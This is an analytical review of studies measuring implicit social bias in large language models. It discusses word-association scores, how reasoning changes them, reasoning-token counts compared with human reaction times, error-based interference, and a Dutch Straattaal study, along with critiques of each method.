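For *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Molly Apsel and Michael Jones gave the LLM Word Association Test to four families of models. They used the 15 stereotypes for which they considered the original results consistent, and tested each one 50 times with reasoning and 50 times without. The table shows the average association scores.

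| Models | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 / o3 | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.462 | 0.461 |

Only the Claude and Gemini rows compare the same model with and without reasoning, because Anthropic and Google let users switch it on and off. The GPT row compares OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which does not reason before answering, with its o3, which always does. These two models also differ in their training, so reasoning may not account for the whole drop in that row.

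Llama 3.3 has no reasoning setting, so Apsel and Jones added "let's think step by step" to its prompt. But they also told the model in the same prompt to write only the word pairs, so it could not write out any reasoning. Its scores hardly changed on any stereotype. The Llama row is therefore very weak evidence that reasoning makes no difference.

The GPT averages in the paper's summary table are also well below the averages of its scores for individual stereotypes, which are 0.590 for GPT-4.1 and 0.192 for o3. The averages for the other three families match. The score fell by about two thirds in both sets of GPT figures, so the discrepancy does not affect the main finding.

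The scoring may exaggerate the drops somewhat. The top scores of 0.998 and 0.997 are consistent with a version of the original formula that has a small constant added. That version gives an answer that uses the same name throughout a score of about -0.5 instead of 0. If reasoning made such answers more common, the average score would fall more than the bias did.

The Claude result is still strong evidence that reasoning can change pairings a great deal. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest score in the table without reasoning and the second lowest with it. A developer comparing models by their association scores would need to know whether each was tested with reasoning.

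Reasoning reduced some stereotypes much more than others. Averaged over the four families, the score for "black" and guilt fell from 0.990 to 0.560, and the score for gender and careers fell from 0.826 to 0.352. The score for skin tone stayed at 0.99. Apsel and Jones attribute this to the everyday meanings of "dark" and "light", whereas a link between "black" and guilt is hard to interpret as anything but racial. This resembles Sun and colleagues' explanation, since reasoning may let a model detect a racial meaning it would otherwise miss.

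Ambiguity does not explain the results for age, however. Claude's score barely changed (0.904 to 0.887), o3 was more biased than GPT-4.1 (0.752 against 0.467), and Gemini's score dropped from 0.868 to 0.104. Gemini's small overall improvement comes entirely from this drop, because without the age stereotype its average would have risen from 0.49 to 0.52.

As in the original study, biases in opposite directions partly cancel out in the averages. With reasoning, Claude scored -0.719 on body weight, so it mostly paired "fat" with the pleasant words. Claude's scores were on average 0.61 away from zero in either direction without reasoning and 0.32 with it. By that measure, reasoning roughly halved the bias, while the published averages fell by more than two thirds.

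These results also may not hold for direct questions. Apsel and Jones cite earlier studies in which reasoning increased bias on some explicit tests.

### Words that keep good or bad company

Apsel and Jones had expected reasoning to reduce bias because of a finding about human learning. People can learn regularities, such as the hidden rules behind a set of letter strings, without trying to, and they do worse when asked to put their reasoning into words. Other researchers had found that language models also do worse at such tasks when they reason first. If associations between groups and stereotypes come from the same kind of learning, reasoning should weaken them, along with associations that have nothing to do with people.

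The second experiment tested this with the neutral verbs from Hauser and Schwarz's study. "Restore" and "provide" tend to appear near good things, while "cause" and "commit" tend to appear near bad ones. The models had to write one word of each kind after clearly positive or negative words, such as "joy" and "nightmares".

Without reasoning, the models tended to pair "restore" and similar verbs with the positive words. The average score was about 0.4 standard deviations above zero. Reasoning did not reduce the score in any of the four families. The GPT and Claude models scored slightly higher with reasoning, though the difference could easily be chance (p = .31 for all models together).

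Apsel and Jones conclude that reasoning does not weaken associations in general. They think it more likely that reasoning leads models to apply values from alignment training. That training teaches models to avoid prejudice against people, but there is no reason for it to cover the words a verb usually appears with. This could also explain why the model families differ, since developers train their models differently. The values might shape the answer from the start, or the model might draft a stereotyped answer and then correct it. The reasoning text might show which of these happens, but Apsel and Jones did not analyse it.

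The explanation is plausible, but the contrast between the two experiments is weaker than it looks, because the first covered 15 topics and the second only one. Five of the 15 social stereotypes also showed no significant change across the four families, so the second experiment's null result could be specific to its single set of verbs.

It is also unclear whether the models treated the verbs as neutral. When Apsel and Jones asked for direct ratings, all four models without reasoning rated the verbs that usually appear with positive words as more positive than the others. The differences were not statistically significant, but with four verbs in each group, only a very large difference would have been. If a model rates "restore" as positive when asked directly, then pairing it with "joy" is consistent with that rating, and reasoning gives the model no reason to change its answer.

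### Asking "could you be wrong?"

A model can also examine its pairings after it has written them. *Could you be wrong* (Hills, 2025) borrows a question that psychologists use to make people reconsider a decision. Hills gave ChatGPT-4o the word-pairing prompt with the names Sara and John. The model gave a perfectly stereotyped answer, with "Sara" after all seven family words and "John" after all seven career words, and Hills then asked it, "Could you be wrong?"

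ChatGPT-4o replied that its answer had followed traditional gender-role stereotypes, which might not be what the user wanted, and offered to revise the list. Hills repeated the exchange more than ten times with similar results and got comparable replies from Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1.

Bai and colleagues had left open whether a model could recognise the stereotypes in its own answers. These models evidently could when shown a list, so lack of knowledge does not explain their stereotyped pairings.

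It is less clear how well the question would work as a remedy. Hills did not score any revised lists, so the exchange shows that the model can describe the bias but not that the model would remove it. The question also suggests to the model that something is wrong, and ChatGPT-4o also began its reply with "Yes" in both of his other examples, about an invented disease and a disputed psychological finding. Asking the same question after harmless pairings, such as flowers with pleasant words, would show whether the model finds fault with those as well. Users are also unlikely to ask the question unless they already suspect a problem.

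### Counting reasoning tokens

Word pairing records only a model's final choice, whereas the human IAT records how much the reversed pairing slows people down. Lee and Lai (2025), in *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, looked for a similar effect in reasoning models by replacing reaction time with the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) a model writes before its answer.

They used the ten tests from the study by Caliskan and colleagues, with the full original word lists. For gender and careers, the procedure was as follows:

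1. Show the model the lists of men's names, women's names, career words and family words.
2. Give it a rule. In the matching condition, it must "always categorize men as related to career and women as related to family". In the reversed condition, men go with family and women with career.
3. Give it one name, such as "Steve", and ask whether it belongs to "career" or "family".
4. Record the number of reasoning tokens.
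5. Repeat this for every name with 20 different wordings of the question, and compare the average counts in the two conditions.

Each of the five models answered 12,920 such questions. On gender and careers, OpenAI's o3-mini used an average of 70 tokens under the matching rule and 99 under the reversed one. Each effect size in the table is the difference between the two averages divided by the spread of the token counts. A positive number means the model wrote more under the reversed rule. The race row shows the first of three tests that used names.

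| Test | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen-3 8B | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| flowers / insects, pleasantness | 1.04 | 0.72 | 1.02 | 1.45 | 0.24 |
| instruments / weapons, pleasantness | 1.26 | 0.68 | 1.23 | 1.84 | 0.34 |
| European / African American names, pleasantness | 0.72 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.15 | -0.32 |
| men / women, career and family | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.20 | -0.64 |
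| men / women, maths and arts | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.47 | -0.74 |
| men / women, science and arts | 1.05 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.20 | -0.56 |
| mental / physical disease, permanence | 0.01 | -0.12 | 0.07 | 0.59 | -0.20 |

o3-mini used 53% more tokens on average under the reversed rule, and the effect was significant in nine of the ten tests. DeepSeek-R1 showed smaller effects in eight tests. All five models wrote more when they had to sort flowers as unpleasant or weapons as pleasant. Lee and Lai report the same for the test on young and old people's names, but Qwen-3 8B's effect there was only 0.07, with a confidence interval from -0.09 to 0.22.

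Lee and Lai describe o3-mini's effects as consistent with those of the human IAT. As with WEAT, only the direction of the effects can be compared, because this calculation uses the spread across questions put to a single model. The statistical analysis accounts for differences between the 20 wordings but not between names, so it provides only weak evidence about whether other names would give the same results.

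All of o3-mini's token counts were multiples of 64, probably because of how OpenAI's system records them, so the measurement is rather coarse. The difference of 29 tokens on gender and careers is less than half of one 64-token step. Lee and Lai argue that rounding affects both conditions equally and that the effects are large enough to detect despite it. That seems reasonable for the averages, but we can learn very little about any single answer from its count.

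### When the model recognises the test

Claude 3.7 Sonnet behaved like the other models on flowers and weapons but showed the opposite pattern on race and gender. On careers, it used 280 tokens under the matching rule and 213 under the reversed one. It also refused most often, in 21% of all cases, mainly in the tests on race.

Claude's extra tokens probably came from writing at length about whether to follow a sexist rule, which has little to do with the task's difficulty. In a statistical analysis of topics, 88% of Claude's reasoning discussed how the task related to bias, compared with less than 4% for the other models whose reasoning Lee and Lai could read. Claude also mentioned the IAT by name in 16% of its answers.

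This does not fully account for the reversal. Claude mentioned the IAT 1,231 times under the reversed rule and 441 times under the matching one, yet it wrote less under the reversed rule. Lee and Lai first attributed the pattern to safety mechanisms, but in another version of their abstract they instead link it to the model's reasoning about bias and stereotypes.

The same problem may affect o3-mini. In the first race test, it averaged 330 tokens under the matching rule and 522 under the reversed one, compared with 64 and 126 in the test with flowers and insects. First names are unlikely to be five times as hard to sort as flowers, so much of the extra text could be about whether the task is acceptable. Researchers cannot check this, because OpenAI lets them count the reasoning tokens but not read them.

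Lee and Lai find o3-mini's refusals particularly worrying because 85% of them occurred under the reversed rule, and they argue that the model suppresses counter-stereotypical content. But nearly all the refusals came from the race tests, where both rules are insulting. The matching rule labels African Americans unpleasant, and the reversed rule labels European Americans unpleasant. The refusals therefore show that o3-mini was less willing to insult European Americans, which is a kind of bias, but not a general resistance to counter-stereotypical statements. Claude had the opposite tendency, with 84% of its refusals under the matching rule.

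The wording of the questions may also have added to the token counts. Some versions reminded the model of the rule, while others asked only for the "best" or "most suitable" category. That could mean the category the rule requires or the one normally associated with the word being sorted. Both readings give the same answer under the matching rule, but under the reversed rule they conflict, and the model has to work out which is meant. The extra tokens would still depend on an association, since there would be no conflict without one, but they could also come from careful reading of an ambiguous question. Comparing token counts for the clear and vague wordings would show how much this matters.

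The test is also less indirect than the human IAT or the word-pairing prompt, because its rule contains an explicit stereotype. It is "implicit" in the methodological sense only because the researchers measure the amount of reasoning and ignore the answer.

### Whether tokens measure effort

Lee and Lai justify the comparison with reaction time by pointing out that a model performs a fixed series of computations for every token, so more tokens mean more computation. Two recent studies offer conflicting evidence on whether this computation resembles human effort.

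Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, timed 120 people on 160 short puzzles. Each puzzle gave the beginning and end of a story and asked which of two events better explained what happened in between. People's response times correlated with the number of reasoning tokens in all seven reasoning models, with correlations from .23 to .55 after correcting for puzzle length. The correlation for DeepSeek-R1, which Lee and Lai also tested, was .33. This extends earlier work by Andrea de Varda and colleagues, who found that DeepSeek-R1's token counts tracked human reaction times across seven kinds of reasoning task.

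In *Pseudowords as probes* (Chen, Loca and colleagues, 2026), the task relied on intuition instead. Italian speakers saw a real word and chose which of two invented words seemed closer to it in meaning, or saw an invented word and chose between two real ones. Some items were consistently harder for people than others, but the number of reasoning tokens that DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini used was not consistently related to this difficulty.

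The IAT is more like the second task. People took roughly ten seconds over each of Arthur's puzzles, long enough to weigh one explanation against the other, but they usually sort a word in an IAT in about a second. A reasoning model has no such time pressure and can write at any length. Lee and Lai suggest repeating their test with a low limit on tokens, which would bring it closer to the human version.

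Even in Arthur's study, a correlation of .33 means human times account for only about 11% of the variation in token counts. Arthur also cites research in which meaningless filler tokens worked as well as written reasoning on some tasks, so the length of the text may not reliably indicate how much processing the model did.

Token counts are therefore a poor substitute for human effort in this kind of task, but they are still useful for comparing a model with itself. If a model regularly writes more when flowers must go with unpleasant words, it handles the two rules differently. Word pairing could not reveal this difference when the final answers are all correct. Calling the difference a bias requires a further argument, and Claude's results show that this argument can fail.

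It is also unclear whether the extra tokens would do harm. In a web post titled *Implicit Bias-like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, Lee imagines a tool for screening job applicants that needs more reasoning to assess a woman in engineering, which might lead to mistakes or a less favourable assessment. But longer reasoning often improves a model's answers, so the woman might instead get a more careful assessment. The experiment compared token counts and did not test decisions about applicants.

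### Counting errors instead

A simpler way to use two blocks is to count mistakes. In *A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models*, Cohen and Kincaid (2026) gave three models one word at a time and had them choose between two pairs of categories. In the matching block, the options for a word such as "salary" would be "Male + Career" and "Female + Family". The first is correct because salaries belong with careers. In the reversed block, the options would be "Male + Family" and "Female + Career", and the second is correct. A model that strongly associates salaries with men might choose the first by mistake.

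The measure, which Cohen and Kincaid call interference, is

ΔP = P(correct in the matching block) − P(correct in the reversed block)

A model that gets 98% right in the matching block and 90% in the reversed one has an interference of 0.08.

Refusals could distort this figure. Suppose a model refuses eight of the 80 words in the reversed block and sorts all the others correctly. If the refusals count as errors, interference is 0.10, although the model never made a stereotyped choice. Cohen and Kincaid therefore estimate the probability that the model gives a valid answer separately from the probability that a valid answer is correct. Both estimates allow for some words being harder than others.

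They tested the association of gender with careers and with science, using 80 words per block. The table gives the estimated interference with 95% credible intervals, the ranges that have a 95% probability of containing the true value under the statistical model.

| Model | Gender and career | Gender and science |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.086 (0.026 to 0.173) | 0.020 (0.003 to 0.057) |
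| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.017 (0.002 to 0.049) | 0.002 (-0.002 to 0.011) |
| GPT-5 | 0.004 (-0.003 to 0.017) | 0.001 (-0.003 to 0.007) |

Cohen and Kincaid call Claude Sonnet 4's result on careers strong interference. It amounts to about seven of 80 words, compared with between one and two words for Gemini and a third of a word for GPT-5. These figures can include fractions of a word because they are estimates, not raw counts.

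Each model also went through each block only once, and a second run could add or remove several errors. The credible intervals account for variation between words, but not between runs or prompt wordings. Cohen and Kincaid shuffled the block labels to check whether chance differences between the blocks could produce the effect, and Claude's interference on careers fell to about 0.004. Such differences are therefore unlikely to explain the seven words, but only more runs could show how stable that number is.

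Separating refusals from errors made little difference here. Claude and Gemini gave at least 79 valid answers in every block. GPT-5 gave 75 in each of its four blocks, so counting the missing answers as errors would have lowered its accuracy equally on both sides of each comparison. Separating them would matter more for a model like Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused a fifth of Lee and Lai's questions, mostly under one of the two rules.

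The ranking of the models may also reflect reasoning more than associations. Cohen and Kincaid used default settings, under which GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro normally reason before they answer and Claude Sonnet 4 does not. A model that writes out the rule first is less likely to make a mistake. Cohen and Kincaid mention the three models' different alignment training as a possible cause. That could also have produced the ranking, and the study's results cannot distinguish between the two explanations. Running Claude with its reasoning switched on would be a simple first check.

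This design measures whether an association is strong enough to override an explicit instruction. Word pairing cannot measure this because it has no correct answer. It only shows which words a model pairs when no rule restricts its choice. A model could follow every reversed rule without error and still write "Julia" after "wedding" whenever the choice is free. GPT-5's near-zero interference is good evidence that it can follow the rule, but Cohen and Kincaid warn against taking it as proof of fairness.

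## 2024 to 2026: what the chat test measures

Researchers disagree about what the free choices in the LLM Word Association Test reveal about the model, and whether "implicit" is the right word for what the test measures.

### What the designers claim

Bai and colleagues claim less than the comparison with the IAT suggests. They see no clear way to compare scores based on reaction times with scores based on chosen words. They define implicit bias as a method of measuring associations indirectly, and say this does not show whether a model or a person is conscious of anything. They recommend the score only as a first indicator of a problem, because it is hard to list every biased decision a model might make.

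Other parts of their article go further. The introduction describes implicit biases in people as less intentional, less controllable and unconscious, and compares alignment training to the way societies teach egalitarian principles while older associations persist. The discussion suggests future research on how "dual systems of bias" emerge. None of the experiments tests whether a chat model has a hidden opinion as well as a public one, though a reader could easily conclude from these passages that it does.

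Supporters of word association methods also disagree about whether the test reveals anything about a model's internals. Abramski and colleagues treat a model's answers as a substitute for its internal representations, much as psychologists infer associations in the mind from behaviour. Bai and colleagues present their test as a measure of behaviour and leave internal representations to embedding-based tests. Wang and colleagues, who studied comment moderation, do not assume that the model has a process resembling human subconscious reasoning, and they use associations purely as a "behavioral diagnostic". Their position is the easiest to defend because it requires no theory of what happens inside the model, but it makes a score useful only to the extent that it helps to find errors.

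A model can score low on Bai and colleagues' bias test and still know the stereotypes. Telling GPT-4 to treat people equally lowered its average score, and that instruction cannot have made it forget any stereotypes. Bai and colleagues do not necessarily want a model with no bias on the test, because it might be "race-blind" and unable to detect stereotypes. Their concern is a good reason not to delete associations from a model, but developers can still aim for a low score.

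### No neutral answer

The human IAT also has only two keys and no neutral option. This matters little because every word has a correct key and the test measures reaction times, whereas the chat test measures the choice itself.

The word-pairing prompt is less direct than BBQ, but it also removes the option of declining to choose, which GPT-4 nearly always took on BBQ's ambiguous questions. Some of the gap between the two results may come from removing that option.

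Forcing a model to choose does not make it prefer one pairing over the other. A model with no preference would give the family words to Ben about as often as to Julia, and its average score over many prompts would be close to zero. This is a good reason to doubt that the format produces the stereotype, but it doesn't show how strong the association is. Researchers could allow the answer "either" to find out how many pairings a model makes only because it has to.

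### Sorting the list into two groups

A model that sees a list with seven words about family and seven about work may infer that the user wants two groups, and give each group one of the names. This can produce extreme scores even when the associations are weak.

Two models with the same associations can get different average scores if they answer in different ways. Suppose both lean slightly towards the stereotype on each of the 14 words. The first model decides word by word and picks the stereotyped name 60% of the time, so its average score is about 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20. The second sorts the list into two groups, then assigns the names in whichever direction most of the words lean in that run, settling ties at random. It picks the stereotyped direction about 77% of the time, so its average is 0.77 − 0.23 = 0.54, and every list scores either 1 or -1.

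Some of the original results look like sorting, such as Claude 3 Opus's extreme but inconsistent answers in the test on Asian surnames. Hills's exchange with ChatGPT-4o also fits. When he asked whether its list could be wrong, the model replied that the right answer depended on criteria he had not specified, such as stereotypes, individual biographies or random assignment. Hills concludes that users and models often interpret a prompt differently. A model's explanation is weak evidence of how it produced its answer, but ChatGPT-4o described the prompt accurately, because the prompt did not specify how to choose.

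Sorting the words into two groups cannot explain why the associations so often run in the same direction. GPT-4 gave "white" the pleasant words in almost every run, but a model that was only sorting would have given them to "black" half the time. Researchers could test how much of the score depends on the contrast between the groups of words by presenting one word per prompt, which would hide that contrast.

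### Words with more than one meaning

Bai and colleagues call the test that pairs "black" and "white" with pleasant and unpleasant words the "racism" test. This assumes that the model interprets the labels as races rather than colors. The human version avoided this ambiguity by using photographs of faces.

"Dark" and "light" have the same problem, and "fat" is also an ingredient. Experiments on how models represent "black" and "white" support the objection for those two words. A second meaning can also hide a stereotype. The average score for "fat" and "thin" was close to zero, but the models might have paired "fat" with more unpleasant words if the label had been "fat people".

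The objection does not apply to labels such as "Julia", "Ben" and "disabled", which have no such second meaning.

### Knowing a stereotype and agreeing with it

People can complete a sexist joke without believing the stereotype behind it, and a model trained to predict text has to learn stereotypes because people write them down. Jessica Hullman points out that we want models to keep many associations with social groups. She expects a model to link yoga more with women than with men because she believes more women do it, at least in Western countries. Even offensive associations can carry information about history or about the stereotypes themselves. She thinks anyone surprised by the word association test's results must assume that developers can remove selected associations across all possible prompts without disturbing the others.

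Whether a model uses stereotypes without being asked to is a more practical question than whether it agrees with them, since it is unclear what agreement would mean for a model and the prompt doesn't ask for its opinion. By that standard, pairing "Julia" with "wedding" counts as a bias, because the prompt never mentions stereotypes. The harm doesn't depend on agreement either. Abramski and colleagues cite research in which people absorbed biases from a model's answers and kept them after they stopped using it.

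But the prompt gives the model only names and words to go on, while someone who asks for help with a shortlist supplies CVs. Few people outside research ask a model to write names after a list of words, so Hullman suggests considering how likely a task is in practice. For a common task such as ranking CVs, researchers could compare the model with people doing the same work.

She also warns that the size of an effect depends on which prompts, models and training runs researchers include. No agreed standards govern these choices, so a large effect is not hard to find. She does not mean this mainly as a criticism of Bai and colleagues, who started from an existing task. Still, GPT-4's average on family and careers fell sharply when synonyms replaced the original words.

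Morehouse, Swaroop and Pan (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Bias Probing Using Lessons from the Social Sciences*, see this as a general problem. They argue that researchers have no principled criteria for choosing a bias test, no system for reconciling tests that disagree, and no formal way to predict when a result will carry over to real users. They propose a framework called EcoLevels for all three tasks. They draw on the social sciences because many of the tests come from studies of people, where researchers have faced similar difficulties. Applying the framework to the word association test would mean stating in advance which behaviour a score should predict.

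### The same Dutch words for people and models

Most of this dispute has gone on without data from people who have taken the chat test. Hedwig Oldenhof, Laura Rosseel, Anna Wegmann and Dong Nguyen collected such data for *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal*. They first gave 83 native Dutch speakers a standard timed IAT. Participants sorted first names, along with six Straattaal words and their standard Dutch equivalents, such as "doekoe" and "geld" (both "money"). Half the names were typical of people with a migration background, such as Samira, and half of people without one, such as Laura.

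Participants were much faster when Straattaal shared a key with the migrant names. Their average D-score was 0.99 (SD 0.34), almost three standard deviations above zero, which implies that nearly all of them showed the effect.

The same people also answered direct questions with a slider on a 100-point scale. They placed Straattaal 45 points closer than standard Dutch to "with a migration background". The correlation between these ratings and the D-scores was .19 and not statistically significant. This is in line with other IAT research, but it is weak evidence that the two tasks measure different things. Almost everyone had the association, which leaves little variation to correlate. With 83 people, the true correlation could also plausibly be anywhere from about zero to .4.

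Oldenhof and colleagues then gave seven models the same direct questions and the word association test in Dutch, using 75 Straattaal words and their standard equivalents for the test. The table shows the average association score and the difference in migration background ratings between Straattaal and standard Dutch.

| Model | Association score | Rating difference |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.87 | 50 |
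| GPT-5.1 | 0.80 | 50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.67 | 34 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.55 | 44 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.48 | -2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.41 | 41 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.05 | -18 |

Using equivalents clearly improves on the original test. A model that linked money with one group would assign both "doekoe" and "geld" to that group, which would not raise its score. A high score therefore has to come from the language variety, not the subject of the words.

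In a pretest, even GPT-5.1 could define only 36% of 228 Straattaal words. The scores fell slightly when the researchers counted only the words each model had defined correctly. The models apparently classified many words as non-standard and assigned them to the migrant name without being able to define them. This looks more like sorting by language variety than associating individual words with the name.

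The researchers also told the models to answer either as someone who uses Straattaal or as someone who does not. The association scores were lowest for simulated speakers and highest for simulated non-speakers. Among the human participants, speakers and non-speakers did not differ significantly in how strongly they linked Straattaal with migration.

Real speakers of Straattaal rated it about 21 points more positively, relative to standard Dutch, than non-speakers did. Changing the models' role from one group to the other shifted this rating by 68 points. The models' ratings evidently reflected ideas about how each group would answer, which supports the view that their responses depend more on knowledge that a prompt can steer than on a fixed attitude.

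### When people take the chat test

Finally, Oldenhof and colleagues gave the chat test to 40 other Dutch speakers. The participants saw the twelve words from the IAT and wrote one of two names after each, with no mention of a time limit. Each person did this four times, with male or female names and with or without labels identifying the language varieties and the groups.

Participants scored 0.84 on average, close to the highest-scoring models. In 100 of the 160 tests, they assigned every word to the name the stereotype predicts. The researchers suspect that participants noticed the two kinds of word and deliberately applied one rule to the whole list, rather than responding automatically. They conclude that in people the test is mainly an indirect measure of explicit attitudes.

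The scores give some further support to the idea that some people sorted by a rule and others did not. The overall average was 0.84, so the 60 imperfect tests must have averaged about 0.57. If everyone had decided word by word, with the same 96% chance of a stereotyped choice each time, about 100 tests would still have been perfect, but the other 60 would have averaged about 0.80. However, differences in how strongly people associate the words could also explain the lower average.

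If the test measured explicit attitudes, its scores should correlate with the direct ratings, but the correlation was not significant. This could be because many scores were perfect, which left little variation. The labels made no difference to the scores. People may have recognised the categories without help, or they may have remembered the labels, since everyone completed all four versions in random order and many had already seen the labels when they reached a version without them.

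### What this implies for models

The human results show that the argument for treating IAT responses as automatic does not extend to the chat test. People taking an IAT have to respond too quickly for much reflection, whereas an untimed list gives them time to notice the contrast and choose a strategy. Oldenhof and colleagues therefore call the chat test "indirect" rather than "implicit", because "indirect" describes how researchers obtain an answer, while "implicit" describes the process that produces it.

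This does not show that models also sort the words deliberately. Oldenhof and colleagues found that the models' answers varied more between words and prompts than people's did, and suggest that models may respond to each word separately. But the people sorted 12 words and the models 150. Even a model with a 96% chance of making the stereotyped choice for each word would make it for all 150 words less than 1% of the time, so we can infer little from the comparison about how models choose their answers.

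The researchers also doubt that the difference between automatic and deliberate thinking applies to models, because a model uses the same parameters for both tasks. In support, they note that the models' association scores correlated with their direct ratings much more strongly than people's IAT scores did. The models' correlation was .58 without labels. With labels it was .67 in their results, although the researchers later give it as .73.

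The correlation may be higher for models than for people simply because the models' scores varied more, which tends to raise correlations. The models ranged from almost no association to a very strong one, while nearly all the people had a strong one. The calculation also included the prompts that told models to answer as speakers or non-speakers. These prompts changed both measures in the same direction, which would produce a correlation by itself.

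A defender of the test could accept the word "indirect" while conceding little, because Bai and colleagues defined implicit bias by how it is measured from the start. The defender could add that chat models' pairings often contradict their direct answers. On age, for example, GPT-4 declined to choose in nearly all of BBQ's ambiguous questions but had a high association score. If the association test measured only what a model states openly, these results should agree better, even allowing for the test's lack of a neutral option.

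The Straattaal study was very unlikely to find such a gap, because the link between Straattaal and migration is partly factual and there is little reason to expect models to deny it. The models differed from people on the more sensitive question of how positive or negative Straattaal is. On average, they rated it about 10 points more negatively than standard Dutch, or roughly 25 when the prompt assigned no role, compared with 44 for the human participants.

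Reasoning lowered some association scores in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, so reasoning models may offer a closer parallel to the difference between quick and considered answers in people. Oldenhof and colleagues kept reasoning to a minimum and recommend studying how it affects language bias.

A more decisive experiment would give the same people both the timed IAT and the untimed list on a topic where people are careful about their answers, such as race. If people with high IAT scores still wrote balanced lists, a model that filled in the same list with stereotypes would be doing something most people avoid. If they also wrote stereotyped lists, the models' answers would look more like an ordinary response to an odd instruction.
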